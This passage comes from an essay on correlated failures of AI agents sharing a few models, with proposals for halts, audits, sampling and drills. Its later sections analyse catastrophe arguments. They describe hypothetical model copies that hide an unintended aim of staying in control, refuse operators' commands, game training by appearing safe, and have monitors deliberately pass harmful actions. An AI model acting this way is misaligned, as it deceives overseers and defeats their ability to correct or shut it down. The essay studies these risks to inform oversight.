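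A narrower halt does less damage. The insurer could let the agents keep paying claims and send only their refusals to staff. If the agents refuse one claim in ten, staff would still receive 40,000 a day, which is too many for them to handle. If the insurer already knows that the problem is with physiotherapy claims, it can hold back only the refusals of those claims and let the rest go through. Good records of why each agent refused a claim therefore make a halt much less disruptive.

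Ordering agents need a simple fallback rule, because shops that stop ordering altogether will run out of stock. For a few days, shops could order only enough to replace what they sell, which at least doesn't amplify changes in demand. They should not all switch their agents back on at once, because agents that have missed several days of deliveries may all place large orders to catch up. Microsoft's engineers had a similar problem in November 2026, when waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers they had restarted.

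Some services can't stop even briefly. Breeden asked whether banks need arrangements that let one institution take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme does. After a shared error, such a backup would help only if it didn't run on the same faulty model.

### Checking how agents behave together

An auditor who examines one firm's agent can find a defect in that agent, but finding a crowding flaw requires testing agents from many firms together. Testers could give all the agents the same bad news, add up their orders, calculate the new price, show it to the agents and repeat. Suppose each of 200 firms' agents responds to the news by selling $50 million of shares. An auditor who saw only one firm's sales would probably find them acceptable, but an auditor who saw all 200 would find $10 billion of sales before the agents had reacted to any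 price change.

Supervisors could also monitor agents at work without seeing each client's trades. In Kohli's method, every investment platform scales its clients' trades so that a typical one has a size of 1, counts purchases as positive and sales as negative, and reports the sum. The effective number of investors is then:

Effective number = (number of clients)² / average of (sum)²

With 1,000 independent clients, purchases and sales mostly cancel and the sum is typically about 32, which gives an effective number of about 1,000 investors. If every client does the same thing, the sum is 1,000 and the effective number is 1. A typical sum of 700 would mean an effective number of about 2. Platforms can combine their sums in encrypted form and add a little random noise to protect clients' privacy. In Kohli's simulation, with 100,000 clients, the noise changed the estimate by about 0.2 percent.

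However, similarity between agents was a poor predictor of market-wide selling. Kohli simulated 240 markets with different settings and tried to predict extreme selling in the second half of each simulation from measurements in the first. Neither the providers' market shares nor the correlation between agents' trades predicted it. An index based on the size of the agents' combined daily trades, the market's volatility and how easily trades move prices explained 56 percent of the variation. The index comes from the same model that produced the markets, so it would probably do worse in real markets. Even so, a supervisor worried about a sell-off should probably watch combined trades first, and use market shares mainly to judge how much damage one failed provider could do.

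Somebody also needs to know which companies depend on which models. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that a model's developer knows many of its weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while a bank or insurer knows how it uses the model but may never hear about the weaknesses. They suggest extending regulation to developers and other suppliers, and argue that checking decisions afterwards becomes ineffective once AI acts autonomously. The argument about later checks is more convincing for trading, where an hour may be too late, than for insurance claims, where a company can still pay a patient it wrongly refused.

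#### The Financial Stability Board's practices

In June, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published 12 draft voluntary practices, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The draft recommends that firms monitor AI systems after introducing them and manage the risk of depending on a few suppliers. It also calls for human approval of high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain size, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

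The FSB strengthened its advice on agents in the final version in October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", because agents may interpret goals in ways a person would not. It warned that what an agent can do may change when it receives new tools or instructions, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). A firm may therefore end up using an agent that behaves differently from the one it approved.

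A trigger based on the size of each transaction would miss many repeated errors. If an agent must ask before selling more than $1 million of shares, 10,000 agents can each sell $900,000 without asking, for a total of $9 billion. A firm could add a trigger based on the combined total, requiring approval once its agents have together sold $100 million in an hour. A similar trigger for claims would alert a person once the agents had refused, say, 50 of one kind in a day, even though each refusal was small.

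Keeping a human in the loop for all of an agent's actions is not a practical alternative, and Breeden called it unlikely to be realistic. Spending just one minute on each of the insurer's 400,000 daily claims would take more than 800 clerks, and a minute is hardly enough to notice that a stroke patient's file lacks a surgery code for a good reason.

### Finding and reopening wrong decisions

Checking a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed shows how many are wrong. Regular checks can also reveal a new flaw within days, before many errors pile up.

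The sample can be small if the flaw is common. If a share f of refusals is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the agents refuse 40,000 claims a day, including 8,000 wrongly refused claims from stroke patients, at least one refusal in five is wrong. A random sample of ten refusals has an 89 percent chance of including at least one of these stroke claims. If a flaw caused only one refusal in 200, staff would need to check about 600 refusals for a 95 percent chance of finding a case. A single case may look like an accident, so staff should also record what went wrong in each one and look for others like it.

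When staff find a flaw, the insurer should reopen every case the flaw affected, not just the ones in the sample. If the first tribunal ruling against Robodebt's averaging had required the government to recalculate every debt based on that method, people who never appealed would have benefited too.

Automatic reopening would also change what an insurer gains from a mistake. Suppose each wrongful refusal saves it $1,000, and 12 percent of the patients appeal and win. The insurer keeps an average of $880 per refusal, so it has little financial reason to look for errors. If one proven error meant paying everyone affected, the insurer would keep nothing, and finding the flaw early would save it interest and staff time. But it might be tempted not to look, which is a good reason to have a regulator choose the sample.

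Flawed decisions are easy to find and reopen when the flaw is a simple rule. The insurer could search for every claim its agents had refused under the twelve-session rule. If the agents use a language model, they may have given thousands of differently worded reasons, and the insurer would have to run all the refusals through a corrected agent and have people check some of the results. Either way, it needs a record of the information and software version used for each decision.

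Payment should not depend on the patient answering a letter, given Michigan's failure to notify people properly. But even prompt payment can't fully make up for some mistakes. An insurer can refund the cost of physiotherapy a year later, but a stroke patient who went without it may have missed the months when it would have helped most.

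## Whether a shared error could become a catastrophe

A stroke patient who misses the best months for therapy may never fully recover, but the health system carries on. Some AI researchers argue that a shared flaw could do permanent damage to a whole society. At its strongest, the argument has five premises:

1. Essential services, such as electricity, payments and food distribution, come to run on agents built from a few models.
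2. Those models share a flaw that ordinary conditions do not reveal.
3. One event triggers the flaw in many places.
4. People can no longer take the work back in time.
5. The loss is then beyond recovery.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each premise has a 50 percent chance of being true when the ones before it are, the chance that all five hold is about 3 percent. At 80 percent each, it is about 33 percent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI wiping out humanity. Because modest differences in confidence change the result so much, examining the premises separately is more informative than estimating their combined probability.

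### Where the argument comes from

The best-known version, *What failure looks like* by AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), begins with a slow failure. Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure, such as reducing reported crime, which is not the same as reducing crime. People correct the measures for a while, but eventually the systems become too complex for them to keep up. The twelve-session rule has the same measurement flaw on a much smaller scale.

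The essay then describes a sudden failure. Training keeps policies that score well, and a policy that seeks influence (which for Christiano includes control of the military) would also score well, because doing a job well is a good way to gain influence. One reason to expect influence-seeking is that many different goals would lead to it. But training changes policies gradually, so it may produce roughly the right behaviour before a model is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to be useful. Christiano does not claim to know how often influence-seeking would arise.

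In this account, society eventually reaches a point where it could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems stop behaving as intended at about the same time. Such a failure is most likely during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack. A few systems fail in response to a local shock and make it worse. Others then face conditions increasingly unlike those in their training, and fail too. Unlike in an ordinary cascade, powerful influence-seeking systems remain afterwards, and people probably cannot get rid of them.

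In the comments below the essay, Christiano says his median expectation is that people will solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of how AI agents interact, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that many agents will probably depend on a few similar models, because few companies can afford to train leading ones. Those agents would share biases, security weaknesses and ways of failing. Overlapping training data could make this worse, as could training models on one another's output. However, they acknowledge that new developers have recently built leading models more cheaply.

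Hammond and colleagues mention eventual loss of control as one possible result of correlated failures, but they do not explain how it would happen. They write that researchers still have to identify the specific causes and steps. Their work therefore supports the argument's early premises better than its later ones.

### A shared mistake or a shared aim

Hammond and colleagues warn that agents trained in the same way might fail together or collude. The two risks require different evidence and different remedies.

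Suppose electricity companies in 20 countries use agents built on the same model to balance supply and demand. A heatwave is hotter than anything in the model's training data, so every agent underestimates demand and keeps too little power in reserve. Several countries lose power because of this shared mistake. Once engineers find it, they can raise the reserves themselves, and the software doesn't stop them.

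Now suppose that training has given every copy of the model a shared aim its operators never intended, which is to stay in charge of the grid. In normal weather, the best way to stay in charge is to run the grid well, so the copies behave exactly as a sound model would. During the heatwave, engineers are too busy to replace the model, and every copy stops accepting their commands.

A shared aim makes a good record much weaker evidence of safety, because a model with the wrong aim could have the same record as a safe one. A mistake appears whenever conditions expose it, but copies with a shared aim would act when people were least able to respond, and might then resist repairs. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* describes an imaginary model, Alex, that understands how its developers train it. While people remain in control, Alex earns the most reward by appearing safe at all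 times.

#### Would the copies act together?

In the comments on Christiano's essay, Richard Ngo objected that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. Ngo observed that society might not survive every world leader launching a coup at once, but that this doesn't make it likely, because the leaders would have to coordinate.

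Wei Dai replied that strong coordination may be unnecessary. During China's Warlord Era, many military commanders seized power for themselves. AI systems might also act early if they expected people to take their influence away. Ngo thought coordination would be difficult for systems about as powerful as today's companies, but fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries.

Copies of one model might need less coordination than generals do. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, two copies often gave the same answer even with no reward for matching. Naming the same city is very different from seizing a power grid, but copies that reason alike might choose the same moment to act without exchanging a message. They could still become rivals if each copy sought influence only for itself.

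#### What evidence a shared aim would need

Leading models cheat on some tests, which shows that training can produce behaviour nobody wanted. This does not establish that the models have a lasting aim, because a model that cheats to pass a test may be pursuing only the score. Cheating also varies a great deal with the task and the prompt, which makes a single fixed aim less likely.

Better evidence would be a model that pursued the same unwanted goal across unrelated tasks, even when this lowered its score, and did so more openly when it appeared that nobody could stop it. Researchers would also need to find the same pattern in copies that different companies had set up. They could give each copy convincing but false signs that its operators had lost control, and see whether the copies all changed their behaviour in the same direction. If none did, the result would be reassuring but not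 conclusive, because the model might have detected the test.

### Will essential services depend on a few models?

The strongest objection to this premise is that organisations give agents little authority today. In the British survey of financial firms, only 2 percent let agents act with broad autonomy.

That could change quickly. *Agents of Change, Indeed*, a newsletter article, reports a June speech in which the Bank of England's Sarah Breeden said that the length of task the most capable models can reliably complete had been doubling about every seven months, and that more recent measurements suggested a period closer to four. Over two years, a seven-month doubling time makes the tasks about 11 times as long, and a four-month one makes them 64 times as long. But agents also need permission to do a job, so the forecast is partly about what boards and regulators will allow, which is harder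 to predict from a trend in test results.

The evidence that firms already depend on outside suppliers is firmer. According to 凤凰网, third parties provided 53 percent of the AI systems that firms in the same survey considered most important. Only 24 percent of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81 percent relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. These figures cover only British finance, so they do not measure how far power grids or hospitals depend on the same models.

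Reid and colleagues expect banks, energy providers and health networks to use large groups of agents. They also warn that caution can increase the danger. If a government adopts one well-tested model for every department, the system is easier to control, but any flaw the tests missed will be in every department.

### Would the flaw stay hidden?

Companies set up their agents differently, so a flaw has many chances to show up early. If one set-up in 1,000 exposes the flaw on an ordinary day, about ten out of 10,000 set-ups will. Somebody may then notice a small failure and warn everyone else.

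Such warnings help only if the flaw causes small failures first. Suppose 10,000 agents each make 40 decisions a day for 250 days, without one serious error. Even if these 100 million decisions were independent tests, they would show only that the error rate in those conditions is probably below 3 in 100 million. If there was no national power cut that year, they provide almost no evidence of how the agents would behave in one. CrowdStrike's faulty file also followed a run of successes that had never tested the part that failed.

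Repairing small failures also changes which flaws remain. Suppose a model has 100 flaws, of which 95 cause minor incidents and five appear only in an emergency. If its developer repairs the 95, the minor incidents stop, but the other five flaws remain. Christiano similarly argues that people who deal well with small failures may never get a medium-sized warning. The repairs are still worth making because they leave five flaws instead of 100, but the absence of incidents does not show that the model has none.

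A shared aim would be harder to conceal than this suggests. Models improve in steps, so an early model might acquire the aim before it was skilled enough to hide it, and developers would have a good chance of catching it. The main objection is that developers might then train the model until they no longer saw the bad behaviour, which could remove the aim or teach the model to hide it better. Christiano warns that giving more influence to systems that seem trustworthy also rewards systems for merely appearing trustworthy.

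Recent incidents have already given some warning. The Bank of England wrote in November that they had further illustrated how difficult it is to control both single agents and groups of them. Companies have a reason to keep their failures quiet, and Hammond and colleagues expect private firms to invest too little in tools for reporting incidents. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500. That should help expose flaws that cause small failures first, but not flaws that have yet to cause any problem.

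### Could one event reach so many places?

One faulty update file from CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world within hours. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects advances in AI to make financial firms update their software more often, with some risk of disruption each time.

The evidence for AI agents comes from simulations. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gu and colleagues, in which one malicious image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. If the number affected doubled each round, for example, it would reach a million in about 20 rounds. The image spreads by contagion, but it can take over each new agent because the agents share a weakness.

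Real companies do not put all their agents in one network, and their access controls differ. An instruction that takes over a shop's ordering agent may never reach a hospital's agents, or those agents may have no tool it could make them misuse. The outages of November 2026 show that several services can fail in the same week without a known common fault.

An emergency can trigger a shared error even without such a network, because it can expose many agents to unfamiliar conditions at once. One failed service can also bring down others. Darius and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a mistake in an AI-run electricity grid that causes a blackout and brings society to a halt. Payments, water pumps and hospitals all need electricity, so a blackout could disrupt them even if their own agents have no flaw.

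### Could people take the work back?

Two defences could keep a failure temporary. Staff could do the work by hand, and institutions could suspend or reverse what the agents had done.

Manual work requires people who still know how to do it. Reid and colleagues warn that staff who only supervise agents lose their skills, and that new staff may have no way to become experts once agents do the junior jobs. Suppose 1,000 people can run a service by hand, and each year 10 percent of those remaining leave and are not replaced. After ten years, 349 are left. If the workload has doubled, they can handle about 17 percent of it.

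Organisations can prevent this by paying for training and regular drills, as airlines do for pilots, but they may be reluctant to keep paying for skills they rarely use. Lewis Silkin reports that firms in the British survey described many of their cloud suppliers as highly critical and difficult to replace, yet only a minority had tested their plans for leaving one.

On AXRP (2021), an AI safety podcast, Christiano imagined people delegating work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. They could not then reverse the change, because they would have no other way to get the work done and because the AI system could stop them. The lack of an alternative would be a problem even if the AIs had only made the same mistake, but they would need a shared aim to actively resist.

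Institutions have reversed automated decisions before. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of the Flash Crash, and Australia repaid Robodebt's victims. To reverse an agent's transaction, a firm must know which system started it, for whom and with what authority, and Business Quarter reports that firms will need ways to find this out. Hammond and colleagues recommend tools for undoing agents' actions, but warn that agents, especially open-source ones, may be hard to restrict after release. Some actions, such as giving a patient the wrong drug, have effects that nobody can undo.

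Halting the agents is also less reliable if the safeguards share the agents' flaw. Dung and Mai (2025) stress that several layers of protection help only to the extent that they fail independently, as with the spare pumps in a nuclear plant. If the agents share a harmful aim, a monitor built on the same model might have that aim too and deliberately let through an action it should block. At least one way of stopping the agents should therefore not depend on any AI model.

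### Would the loss be permanent?

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that AI could not easily cause human extinction. Countries have also rebuilt after wars and famines that killed millions. The Existential Risk Observatory, which studies threats to human survival, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that once people had lost control, they would probably never regain it, so the AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

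That reply is reasonable if the AI has plans, but it does not apply to a shared mistake. Grid agents that misjudge a heatwave have no further goal after the blackout, and they do not fight the engineers who replace them. The loss would be permanent only if the mistake did more damage than the survivors could ever repair. A shared mistake could plausibly cause an enormous disaster, but the case that the loss would be permanent is weak. A shared aim would better explain why the loss might last, but there is much less evidence that any model has one.

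Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include broader disasters. A continent that lost electricity for two months might recover within a decade, so the outage would not count as a catastrophe in the sense of the fifth premise. But it could still kill a great many people, so even someone who rejects the rest of the argument would have reason to prevent it.

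### What would weaken each premise

| Premise | Support so far | Observation that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Essential services depend on a few models | Some evidence from finance; mostly forecast elsewhere | Models keep improving for years, but operators still give agents little control or use models with different errors |
| A shared flaw stays hidden | Good evidence for shared mistakes; little for a shared aim | Flaws that appear in emergency drills have nearly always caused small failures before |
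| One event triggers it in many places | Real cases in ordinary software; simulations for AI agents | In joint exercises, the same shock makes different organisations' agents fail in different ways, or not at all |
| People cannot take the work back in time | Forecast, with early signs such as untested exit plans | Staff regularly run services by hand for as long as a repair would take |
| The loss is beyond recovery | Forecast; past recoveries count against it for a shared mistake | Services recover from a very large joint failure, and capable models accept shutdown even when they appear able to avoid it |

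Manual drills are probably the easiest of these tests to arrange. A grid operator could switch off its agents for a weekend in spring, when demand is low, and have engineers run the network. The drill should also test the controls, because engineers who know how to balance a grid still can't do it if their commands have to pass through the software they are trying to replace.
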